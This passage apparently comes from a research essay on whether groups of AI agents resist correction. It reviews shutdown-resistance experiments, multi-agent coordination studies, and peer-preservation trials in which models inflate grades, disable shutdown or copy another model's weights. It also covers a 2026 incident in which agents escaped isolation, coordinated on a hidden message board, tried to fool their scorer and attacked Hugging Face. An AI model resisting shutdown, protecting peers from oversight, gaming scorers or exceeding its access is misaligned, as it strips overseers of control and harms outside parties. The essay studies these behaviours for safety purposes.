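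Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish between a person switching a robot off and lightning doing so, because only the person's decision is evidence of what she wants. A ReplicaSet treats every Pod deletion like the lightning, replacing the Pod even if the operator deleted it on purpose. Only the specification determines how many Pods it maintains. An operator who knows this can easily correct the cluster by changing the specification, but one who doesn't may keep deleting Pods that the ReplicaSet then replaces.

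### Telling fault tolerance from resistance

Fault tolerance means that a system keeps working or recovers after it loses a part, whatever caused the loss. A system has an interest in avoiding correction if the correction would interfere with a goal it is pursuing and it acts to prevent that interference. In either case, the system can undo what an operator has just done. We can tell the two apart by changing the goal and seeing whether the resistance changes with it.

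Suppose the shop stops selling milk. Shutting down the forecaster would no longer do any harm, but the monitor still restarts it because the program is on its list. The restart is fault tolerance, since a system that had been blocking the owner to keep milk in stock would now have no reason to continue.

The cluster needs a more careful version of the test because the number of copies is part of the specification. If the operator lowers the number from three to two and then deletes the surplus Pod, the controller does not replace it, so the resistance has changed with the goal. We should instead change the purpose that the copies serve. For example, copies that run a website selling tickets for a concert have no purpose once the concert is over, but the controller will still replace any that fail.

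We should also check whether the system interferes when an operator changes the goal. The argument of Soares and colleagues implies that an agent whose goal was to have three copies would have a reason to stop the operator from lowering the target number, since fewer copies would then remain. The controller does nothing to prevent changes to that number.

The timing of resistance also provides evidence about whether it serves a system-wide goal. In the 30-day example, avoiding correction helps the goal only while more than ten days remain, so resistance that served the goal should stop in the last ten days. A fixed repair rule would work the same way throughout the month. The paper *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to test how AI agents respond to shutdown requests by inserting the requests at different points in records of agents doing ordinary tasks. Researchers could test whether a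 composite's resistance depends on timing by doing the same with records of the whole composite, including the messages between its components.

The test can mislead if it ends too soon. The chain's second machines would keep taking over for a while after the shops stopped selling milk, which looks like fault tolerance. At the next comparison, head office would see that they cost 20 and bring in nothing, and remove them. If people or programs regularly retrain or rearrange a composite, the test has to continue through at least one round of retraining or rearrangement.

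A language model's response to a vague instruction can be mistaken for a goal. Thorstad reports experiments in which a model works through a series of mathematical problems and learns that asking for the next one will shut it down. Some models got around the shutdown and kept working. Grok 4 did so 67 per cent of the time even when told to allow the shutdown although it would interrupt the task, but only 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

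A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models no longer resisted shutdown when told how to let it happen. The resistance also disappeared when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased resistance in a model trying to preserve itself. The simpler explanation is that the models were trying to finish the task and were unsure which instruction took priority. These experiments involved single models. In a composite, a clarified instruction would also have to reach every component that had acted on the old one.

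### Myopic optimisers and far-reaching plans

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hubinger defended a single model that optimises something about its own next action, such as how closely the action matches what a particular process would do. His example was HCH, a process in which an imaginary person answers questions with help from further copies of the same process. To match HCH's answer to a question about the next ten years, the model may have to think about all ten years. But it does this only to match the answer, and what happens afterwards has no bearing on how well it meets its objective. Hubinger concluded that a model like this could do powerful long-term work without ever having an incentive to deceive anyone.

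One commenter, arguing as Yudkowsky might, objected that if the imitated process would deceive people, an accurate imitation would too. Hubinger agreed, and said that the solution is to imitate a process that wouldn't. TekhneMakre objected that a model that reasons about distant consequences is likely, by default, to end up with values about them. Hubinger accepted that this is the default, but claimed that a model could reason about distant consequences without having values about them. He thought that getting training to produce such a model was the hardest part of his proposal.

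If Hubinger is right, a capable component can fail condition 2, and its own objective gives it no reason to avoid correction. This doesn't settle what a composite of such components would do. Hubinger listed a myopic model creating non-myopic agents among the problems to rule out, though he thought these problems were not very hard to solve.

Yudkowsky endorsed the principle that successful long-range plans require long-range reasoning somewhere. This principle applies to a group of myopic reasoners, but it doesn't imply that the group has a reason to avoid correction. Suppose several services write a ten-year plan for the shop and then shut down. The owner can throw the plan away, and nothing in the group will respond.

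The danger is greater if the composite also carries out the plan. Suppose one service proposes ways of keeping milk on the shelf for 30 days, another estimates the value of each, and a third sends the best one to an executor. If the estimates include the 0.2 chance of a stop, the plan with the rented machine scores 280 and the plan without it scores 240. The executor receives "rent a second machine" as its task for the day and does so. Each service has done its own job well, and none gains anything if the system survives until next week. But the composite has still avoided correction, because someone asked for the plan with the best result over 30 days.

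In this case, the reason to avoid correction comes from the question the services were answering. An owner who reads the plan before approving it can remove the rented machine. The owner could also tell the services to exclude the chance of a deliberate stop from their estimates. The services would then rent the machine only if it was worth 20 as protection against power cuts.

### Hard to correct without a goal

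An assembly with no system-level goal can still be difficult to correct. Suppose a café and a bakery near the shop start using its forecasts to plan their own orders. The café and bakery will run out of milk if the owner stops the forecaster, so the owner keeps putting it off. No component has information about the café, and none has acted to prevent the correction. Similarly, Adam would find it just as hard to brake if Bob's car followed closely because of a faulty sensor.

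Sometimes stopping immediately would be dangerous. Soares and colleagues ask what a system constructing a building should do when it receives a shutdown command. Abandoning its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built first would require parts of the system to keep running for hours or days. This delay looks like resistance, although it may be what the operator would want.

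An operator may also be unable to stop a composite by switching off any single part. Operators can run a Kubernetes cluster's management programs so that if a built-in controller fails, another part takes over its work. This helps when a machine breaks, but stopping one faulty controller may then achieve little. The cluster does keep its specifications where all the controllers can read them. A network of services from several companies might have no shared specification, so the operator would have to ask each company to make the change.

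Shutdown commands may not reach every part of a system, either. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent whose reward for shutting down exactly equals the reward it would otherwise get will not give up any reward, however small, to make the systems it creates obey shutdown commands. If adding such a command to a crane's software took an extra minute and slightly reduced the agent's reward, the agent would leave it out. An operator could then stop the agent while the crane kept moving. An orchestrator that starts its own workers could cause the same problem.

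*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of values meets all the requirements in *Corrigibility*, even for agents that copy themselves. According to the paper, the remaining task is the ordinary machine-learning problem of training accurate measures of those values. Developers of a composite would also have to deal with components they didn't build.

Obstacles that don't come from a goal usually don't return after someone removes them. Once the café and the bakery have their own forecasts, the owner can switch off the forecaster and take it off the monitor's list without meeting a new obstacle. If a composite were pursuing a goal and could plan, removing one obstacle might lead it to create another. An operator can check for this by rehearsing a full shutdown several times while little depends on the system, and fixing whatever got in the way each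 time.

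## Experiments on groups of language models

An operator who rehearses a shutdown learns about only one system. To find out whether groups of language models tend to develop goals that their members lack, researchers need experiments they can repeat hundreds of times while changing one thing. Three recent studies come close, although each measures something slightly different from a goal.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

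In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) set out to distinguish an integrated group of agents from a mere collection. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played a guessing game. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents then learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many agents were playing.

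Agents that all use the same method usually fail. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 213, and every agent starts at 25, for a total of 250. They all lower their guesses, then raise them, and end up switching between 21 and 22, for totals of 210 and 220. To reach 213, three agents could guess 22 while the other seven guess 21, but they have no way to agree on who guesses which number. Groups of people solve the game by settling into complementary roles.

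Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups playing under each:

- The plain prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
- The persona prompt adds a short description of a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt includes a persona and also tells the agent to think about what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

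### Synergy and the practical criterion

Synergy is information that several things provide together but not separately. If you toss two coins, seeing one doesn't tell you whether they match, but seeing both does.

One of Riedl's tests, the practical criterion, looks for synergy in the way a group's present state predicts its next one:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t (the total minus the target), and Xₖ,ₜ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits of information A provides about B. Riedl sorted each quantity into two levels, high and low, because short games provide too little data for a finer scale. A positive S means the group's error provides more information about its next error than the members' guesses do when the information from each guess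 is measured separately and added up.

Suppose all ten agents swing together between high and low. The present error predicts the next one perfectly, which provides 1 bit of information, but each agent's guess provides the same bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. If nine agents never changed their guesses and the tenth did all the adjusting, the score would be 0, because the tenth agent's guess would predict as much as the total does. Such a group might hit the target every time. A low score therefore doesn't show that a group lacks a goal, especially in a hierarchy where one component makes most of the adjustments.

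Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of agents, and the information that any three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error.

To see how much of a score could be due to chance, Riedl recalculated it after scrambling the record of each game. One method swaps the guesses among the agents within a round, which leaves the total unchanged but removes any consistent roles. Another rearranges short blocks of rounds, which disrupts how the agents adjust to each other over time. If the real record scores much higher than the scrambled ones, the score depends on whatever the scrambling destroyed.

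### What the theory-of-mind prompt changed

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of games gave a significant result, meaning a score that scrambled records would match less than 5 per cent of the time. Chance alone should produce significant results in about 5 per cent of games, so no single game is good evidence of synergy, and Riedl's conclusion depends on pooling the games. The pooled result was highly significant under every prompt, although a few extreme values can strongly affect the pooling method he used. In a separate test, the scores were typically above zero after correction for chance and for trends over time. This evidence was strongest for the plain prompt (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest for the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.02).

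The evidence is mixed on whether the theory-of-mind prompt increased synergy. Significant synergy between pairs appeared in 18 per cent of groups under this prompt, compared with 37 per cent under the plain prompt and 44 per cent with personas alone. But when Riedl measured synergy over only the first ten rounds, he estimated that the prompt indirectly improved performance by increasing synergy, though this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.053). A clearer change was that three agents' guesses helped to predict the group's next error under this prompt but not under the other two. The agents also differed from one another more consistently. Riedl concludes that the prompt turned an aggregate of agents into an integrated, goal-directed unit.

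"Integrated" is a reasonable description if it means the agents had distinct roles and their behaviour fitted together stably. But three agents predicted the next error no better than the best pair among them, so the pattern was fairly simple. The prompt also asked the agents to complement the group, so they did not do so spontaneously.

The integrated groups did not win significantly more often, either. Synergy and redundancy (overlap in the information the agents provide) predicted success only in combination.

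Some of the results depend on the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple trends over time, the theory-of-mind groups were the only ones without significant synergy between pairs. When he instead removed the behaviour expected from simple programs that each search for the number separately, only the theory-of-mind groups had significant synergy between pairs.

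He repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. The table shows how often the groups found the number.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped every model, and it did not seem to matter which personas a group had. Adding the instruction to consider the other agents raised the success rate only for Llama 3.1 70B. On the practical criterion, the pooled result was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 but not for the other two models. However, the Gemini groups with personas passed the separate test of corrected scores.

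Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often failed to settle on a guess when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. Some agents' reasoning included the possibility that the others might have changed their guesses, but didn't reach a decision about how to respond. Riedl had to add an instruction for agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

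These measures test whether a group is more than a set of separately predictable parts, but not whether it has a goal. A group that swung between too high and too low forever would have a perfectly predictable error without ever reaching the hidden number. Every agent's prompt also stated the goal of reaching that number, so the members already had this goal.

Each game ended as soon as the group succeeded, so we don't know whether a group would return to the target after a disturbance. Changing the hidden number halfway through would test this. Researchers could test for a collective agent, as Jørgensen and colleagues define it, by restricting a few agents to low guesses and checking whether a model that treats the group as one agent correctly predicts how the others compensate.

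### AI organisations and single agents

Riedl's agents had no goal that conflicted with reaching the number. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave agents tasks whose most profitable solutions cause harm. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published set of principles that it calls a constitution. The researchers define an AI organisation as a group of language-model agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal.

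In ten of the twelve tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a business proposal. The requests draw on US enforcement cases, such as those over discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests. The consultancy's members have roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and they communicate by e-mail. A communications director writes the final proposal. For comparison, a single agent running on the same model gets the request and a list of the roles, and simulates the discussion.

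In the other two tasks, a project manager divides software work among programmers, who approve one another's code. The first task is to build a system that recommends news articles, using data in which false articles tend to attract more views. The second is to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

Seven language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics score reflected how well the proposal followed Anthropic's constitution. The researchers scored the software by running it and measuring, for example, how many cases of sepsis it missed.

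With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business value, but their proposals scored 2.92 points lower for ethics. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals scored highly for ethics. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points.

In one task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer or minority households that keep refinancing their loans. A single agent refused to target these households and suggested fairer products, scoring 2 for business and 7 for ethics. An organisation of agents proposed to find such customers in postal districts with household incomes below $45,000, and to keep records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

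### How the limits disappeared

The researchers read the agents' messages and found two main reasons for the gap. One was the division of labour. Agents with a view of the whole project raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, simply did them. Managers tended to leave ethical limits out of the sub-tasks they handed on, and a limit left out of a sub-task usually had no effect on it.

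The other was that objections did not reach the final proposal. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped e-mailing it and continued without it. Suppose an agent refuses a job 30 per cent of the time. If five such agents decide independently and any one of them is enough to get the job done, it goes undone only when all five refuse, which happens 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24 per cent of the time. Copies of one model would probably tend to refuse the same jobs, so the actual drop from 30 per cent would be smaller.

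Review by other agents did not reliably help. In one run of the news task, a programmer proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The programmer responsible for ranking the articles approved it, despite having written a more balanced method.

In another run, the organisation's documentation gave its aim as minimising misinformation, but its code ranked articles higher the more misleading they seemed, so 88 per cent of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent's program. The same ranking would suit a list of articles for moderators to check, so the organisation may have mixed up two parts of the program.

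### How robust is the gap?

People who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated the organisations' work as less ethical. In a sample of 74 proposals, the organisations' averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single agents' averaged 0.72. The raters were members of the public, and only one person rated each proposal, so the ratings are better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its exact size.

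Shen and colleagues also varied the consultancy's structure, size, roles and communication links across 90 organisations. None of these had a strong effect on the gap. In some organisations, they told a proportion of the agents to ignore ethics. The best combinations of business value and ethics always came from organisations whose members all had the same kind of instructions.

The choice of model mattered much more. The next table compares organisations with single agents for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

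| Task | Business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Business advantage, Opus 4.5 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.550 | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, both single agents and organisations became more ethical with the newer model, so the gap between them stayed the same.

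Shen and colleagues also found large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4, but no general gap for OpenAI's models. Single agents running on GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores. Organisations running on GPT-5-mini often failed to send e-mails in the right format, and did worse than single agents on business value. When the researchers graded OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own published principles, they found differences in only some tasks.

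In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the business advantage almost disappeared along with the ethics gap. This suggests much of the advantage came from accepting harmful solutions, and less from good teamwork. Extra computation could also make an organisation look better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes dividing a group's performance by the best a single agent can achieve with the same resources. Shen and colleagues partly controlled for this in the software tasks by giving the single agent more attempts to improve its code.

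### A new goal or an old one without its limits?

The organisations pursued the client's goal more effectively than single agents did, but the goal was not new, because it came from the client and all the agents were working on the client's request. The change was in how much weight the final proposal gave to avoiding harm.

We can describe this with the objective B − λH, where B is the business score, H is the number of points a proposal loses for ethics, and λ is the weight on harm. In the lending example, the organisation's proposal has B = 5.5 and H = 4.5, while the single agent's has B = 2 and H = 0. The organisation's proposal scores higher when 5.5 − 4.5λ > 2, which means λ is below about 0.78. The two choices therefore fit the same objective with different weights, so we don't need to suppose the organisation wanted anything the client had not asked for.

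No agent chose the lower weight for the organisation as a whole. It resulted from how managers divided the work and how agents passed on one another's contributions. This shows that a group of agents may not respect the limits its members respect. However, it is weak evidence of a system-level goal in any stronger sense, because an organisation whose code does the opposite of what its documentation describes looks more like a group of separate agents than a single agent.

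Researchers could investigate further by writing the ethical limits into every sub-task. If the gap then disappeared, the missing instructions would explain it. If the organisation kept finding new ways around the limits, that would be better evidence that it was pursuing a goal of its own.

The study compares what organisations and single agents produce, so it tests whether a property of the members carries over to the organisation. It does not test persistence after the specification changes, because each organisation completed one assignment and stopped. It also does not test resistance to correction or peer-preservation, in which AI agents try to protect one another from shutdown.

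### Agreement on a meaningless choice

Agents can also settle on a common outcome when nobody has given them a task. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied how language models choose between two options when neither is better (*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, *Science Advances*, 2026). Their 2024 preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, describes the method in detail.

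At the start, half the agents support the letter k and half support z. At each step, the program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others with the letters they support. The prompt describes the others as the agent's friends, and the agent replies with the letter it wants to support. The prompt contains no instruction to agree with anyone, and the agent has no memory of earlier steps. The researchers keep swapping the letters at random so that a model's slight preference for one letter does not affect the result.

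Let m be the difference between the numbers of supporters of the two options, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The majority force, β, measures how reliably an agent follows the majority, with higher values meaning more reliably. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2, and an agent with β = 3 chooses that option about 77 per cent of the time. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo departed from this pattern, sometimes going against a small majority.

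The same equation describes a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. Small majorities fade away if β is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Even when they grow, the group may not fully agree, because a few agents keep choosing the other letter.

We can estimate how strong the majority force β has to be for everyone to agree. Even when all the others support one letter, an agent picks the other letter with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is roughly e^(−2β) when β is large. A group of N agents therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This is less than one if β is greater than ½ ln N, the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. The threshold is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. With β = 2, the smaller group would have about 0.9 dissenters and the larger one 18.

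For most models, β also falls as the group grows, because the agents follow the majority less closely. Together, these two effects give each model a critical group size. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group size tested. Beyond the critical size, a group could still agree by chance, but the expected time to agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents.

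At the other extreme, groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached full agreement in 20 attempts. Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's *Group size effects in multi-agent large language model (AI) systems* (2026) reports that the strength and form of a group's biases also vary with its size, so a test on ten agents may not reliably predict how a thousand will behave.

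### Why a stable state is not yet a goal

A group that reliably reaches agreement meets Flint's broad definition of an optimising system. From almost any starting point, it moves to one of two states, everyone choosing k or everyone choosing z, and it returns to that state if someone changes a few agents' letters. But the same is true of the magnet. We can already predict the group's behaviour from each agent's tendency to follow the majority, and saying that the group wants to agree adds nothing to that prediction.

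The group had no preference between the two states, since it started evenly split and chance decided which one it reached. The agents could also reach agreement only by naming a letter. If they could have sent messages or removed dissenters from the list, the experiment could have shown whether they would find another method when the usual one failed. The experiment tests whether a collective state is stable, but not flexible pursuit or anticipation.

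De Marzo is similarly cautious about the result. He called majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*). He told ScienceAlert that the results do not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

A stable state can still cause trouble for an operator. In a follow-up preprint, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo and four colleagues used opinions on subjects such as environmental policy and social justice, where models do have preferences. They took a population of 50 agents and added stubborn ones that all supported an opinion contrary to the models' safety training, then later removed them. If there were enough stubborn agents, the whole population adopted their opinion and kept it after they left.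 The remaining agents had no individual memory and their weights had not changed, but each one still saw a majority for the new opinion.

This state persists because each agent copies what it sees, and nothing in the population acts to protect it. That makes it doubtful that the state is the population's own goal, though it might seem to qualify under the three senses discussed earlier because the agents did not favour it individually and it outlasted its cause. An operator could add stubborn agents on the other side until the majority flipped back, and the population would do nothing in advance to prevent this. Hiding the agents' opinions from one another should also flip the majority back, because they would then rely only on their own preferences.

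The same thing could happen in a service network with a shared memory. ScienceAlert gives the example of programming agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code they work on. Replacing the agent that first used the function would achieve little, since the others would still find it in the code. The operator would have to change the code as well.

### Results from older models

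Developers have since replaced all the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models in these three studies with newer ones. The majority-force experiments used the oldest models, from 2023 and the first half of 2024. In Riedl's study, only Qwen3 came out after GPT-4.1. Shen and colleagues repeated their work with a newer Claude model, Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has also replaced.

The behaviour of current models in groups is difficult to predict. De Marzo and colleagues found that the critical group size generally grew with a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so newer models may be able to agree in much larger groups. But GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 Turbo, and groups of it lost agreement at less than a tenth of the size. In the work on AI organisations, the ethics gap nearly closed with the newer model in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but did not change in the news task. An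 operator who upgrades the model behind a group of agents therefore has to test the group again, even if the new model performs better alone.

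## Cases in which groups of AI agents worked against oversight

None of those experiments gave a group of agents the chance to resist an operator. Three cases from 2026 come closer to doing so. In one set of experiments, language models protected other models from shutdown. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in breaking into another company's systems. In a Google DeepMind study, cheating spread through a group of agents whose instructions forbade it.

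Such behaviour could come from a goal of the group, as when a crew works together to put up a marquee. It could also come from a disposition that the members share, as when commuters all open umbrellas in a shower. Each member would then act the same way in the same circumstances, whatever group it was in.

The agents in these cases were not myopic. They planned ahead and worked through tasks with many steps, some of them for days. The cases are therefore better evidence about groups of capable agents than about systems of myopic components.

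### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Potter and colleagues gave language models routine office tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. A follow-up preprint by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the design. The model works as an agent at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its stored memory contains a record of trust games with a second agent and the resulting trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In one task, the model has to grade the second agent's work, and company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below 80 per cent. In another, it has to clear a server that holds the second agent's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It receives no instruction to protect the other agent.

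The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and three models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other agent, for example by raising its grades, disabling the shutdown or saving its weights. They did so even for agents with a poor record of cooperation, but more often for trusted ones. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted agent in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a trusted agent's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, arguing that the shutdown was unethical.

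Those are the highest rates, and they may not be stable. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tested five of the models and mostly found the same trend, with more protection for more trusted agents. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged set-up.

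Only one model acted in each trial. The second agent was a name in a memory file and a set of figures or answers that the researchers had prepared. Since no group was present, the experiments measure a disposition of single models rather than a goal held by a group.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models behaved this way. Possible causes include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) points out that the researchers define peer-preservation by the models' behavior and do not claim that the models have social motives.

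The replication makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation. In it, researchers replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, but kept the same history of cooperation. Across the four models tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI agent.

The follow-up preprint varies the design in other ways that could rule out some explanations. In the original experiments, the two agents had names such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2", so one variation makes the second agent a different company's model. Another replaces the second agent's weights with a database of customer transactions. A model that rescued the database just as often might simply be reluctant to delete valuable files. The standard prompt includes an instruction to make a plan and a statement that the model needs no permission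 to complete its task, so the researchers also ran a version without either. They also added explicit instructions to comply. According to the preprint's full title, models resist "in defiance of user instructions".

### How mutual protection can block an operator

Models with this disposition could make a composite hard to correct even if none of them protected itself. Suppose agent A grades B, B grades C, and C grades A, and the operator shuts down any agent that fails. All three do work that deserves to fail. Each would grade itself honestly if asked, but it passes the agent it grades 90 per cent of the time. If the grades are independent, all three agents survive a round with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, and all three fail only once in a thousand rounds.

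An operator who asked each agent separately whether it would accept its own shutdown would find no problem. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites a proof by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can resist it as a group.

The ring's behaviour can be explained without a system-level goal. The operator could test for one by making A's bad work put the whole ring at risk, so that B and C can continue only if A is shut down. A group that pursued its own survival would let A fail. If C still passed A, a habit of protecting a neighbour would be the better explanation. The operator could also put an outsider in A's place. The replication included a version of this test, with a human employee as the outsider, and the models protected the employee too.

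Real models may not fit the example exactly, because the presence of another agent can also make them protect themselves. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials on average when another agent was present, compared with 1 per cent when it was alone. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated their own survival as important for the other agent's sake.

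### The message board of July 2026

The second case involved a real group. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got past several restrictions during the episode.

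These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Many of the agents on the board had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents with such tasks all wanted to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Much of this effort was based on the mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The investigators understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

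The agents also divided up the work. About ten hours after starting the board, one agent handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor reasoned that it should delegate, and while active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to "lanes".

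### Did agents give up their own runs?

Wijk and colleagues describe "self-risking experiments", in which an agent tried something that could ruin its own attempt at its task in order to get information for the other agents. In a number of cases, the agent crashed, broke or ended its own run while providing useful results. Some agents recruited others for these experiments and put considerable pressure on them to take part.

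How much this tells us about a group goal depends on what the volunteers had to lose. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing its own task, and the experiment would reduce this to zero. It would also raise the chance of passing by g for each of N other agents. An agent that counts only its own result should refuse whenever p is above zero. One that counts every agent's result equally should accept if

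N · g > p.

With 300 other agents and g = 0.001, the left side is 0.3. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of passing would then sacrifice something for the group, but an agent with no chance of passing would give up nothing by its own standard.

Many of the recruits seem to have been close to the second case. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One told an agent that it had nothing to lose because the scorer would disqualify it anyway. An agent in that position might agree for the sake of the group, or just because another agent had asked. Volunteers with a good chance of passing would be much stronger evidence of a group goal.

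A single agent trying to maximize passes would also try its riskiest experiments on the runs with the least to lose, so treating the board as one agent predicts this choice quite well.

### One agent or many?

The agents on the board had a common aim and divided the labour. But the aim was also an individual one, since each agent with an impossible task already had a reason to look for a way to pass it. The board's first message was an agent's request for help with its own problem. A method that fooled the scorer would help every agent, and one agent could use it without disadvantaging the others, so even agents that cared only about their own scores had good reason to share what they found.

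Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved some results that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The group was also flexible about its methods. Hundreds of agents switched to the Hugging Face attack when it began to look promising, and the successor agent seems to have lost interest when its searches there found nothing useful.

Other evidence counts against treating the board as a single agent. Agents duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict. Some impersonated others, so the agents eventually devised a way of signing messages.

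The evidence about persistence is mixed. Agents handed over notes, which let the work continue beyond one agent's budget, and some arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended. An agent whose objective ended with its run would gain nothing from that. But early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, and no agent rebuilt the campaign before access was cut off the next day. A lack of useful results may also have contributed to the decline, so the decline does not show that the group depended entirely on its coordinators.

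Anderson points to an earlier sign of persistence, when agents set up a new message board after OpenAI had erased a previous one without noticing it. But the new board belonged to new runs, and its founder did not know that other agents had started a separate board five hours earlier. Similar agents facing similar difficulties could have had the same idea several times without any one group surviving from June to July. Agents had also used unauthorised boards during training since May, so they may have learned the habit.

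The group worked against oversight, but there is little sign that it tried to prevent its own shutdown. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that tried to falsify their records reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. When Hugging Face shut them out, some of the remaining agents waited, and one reported to the board that its line of work was dead. The third of the four conditions for resistance to correction is the most doubtful here, because the agents don't seem to have had any warning that their runs would stop.

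### Limits of the investigation

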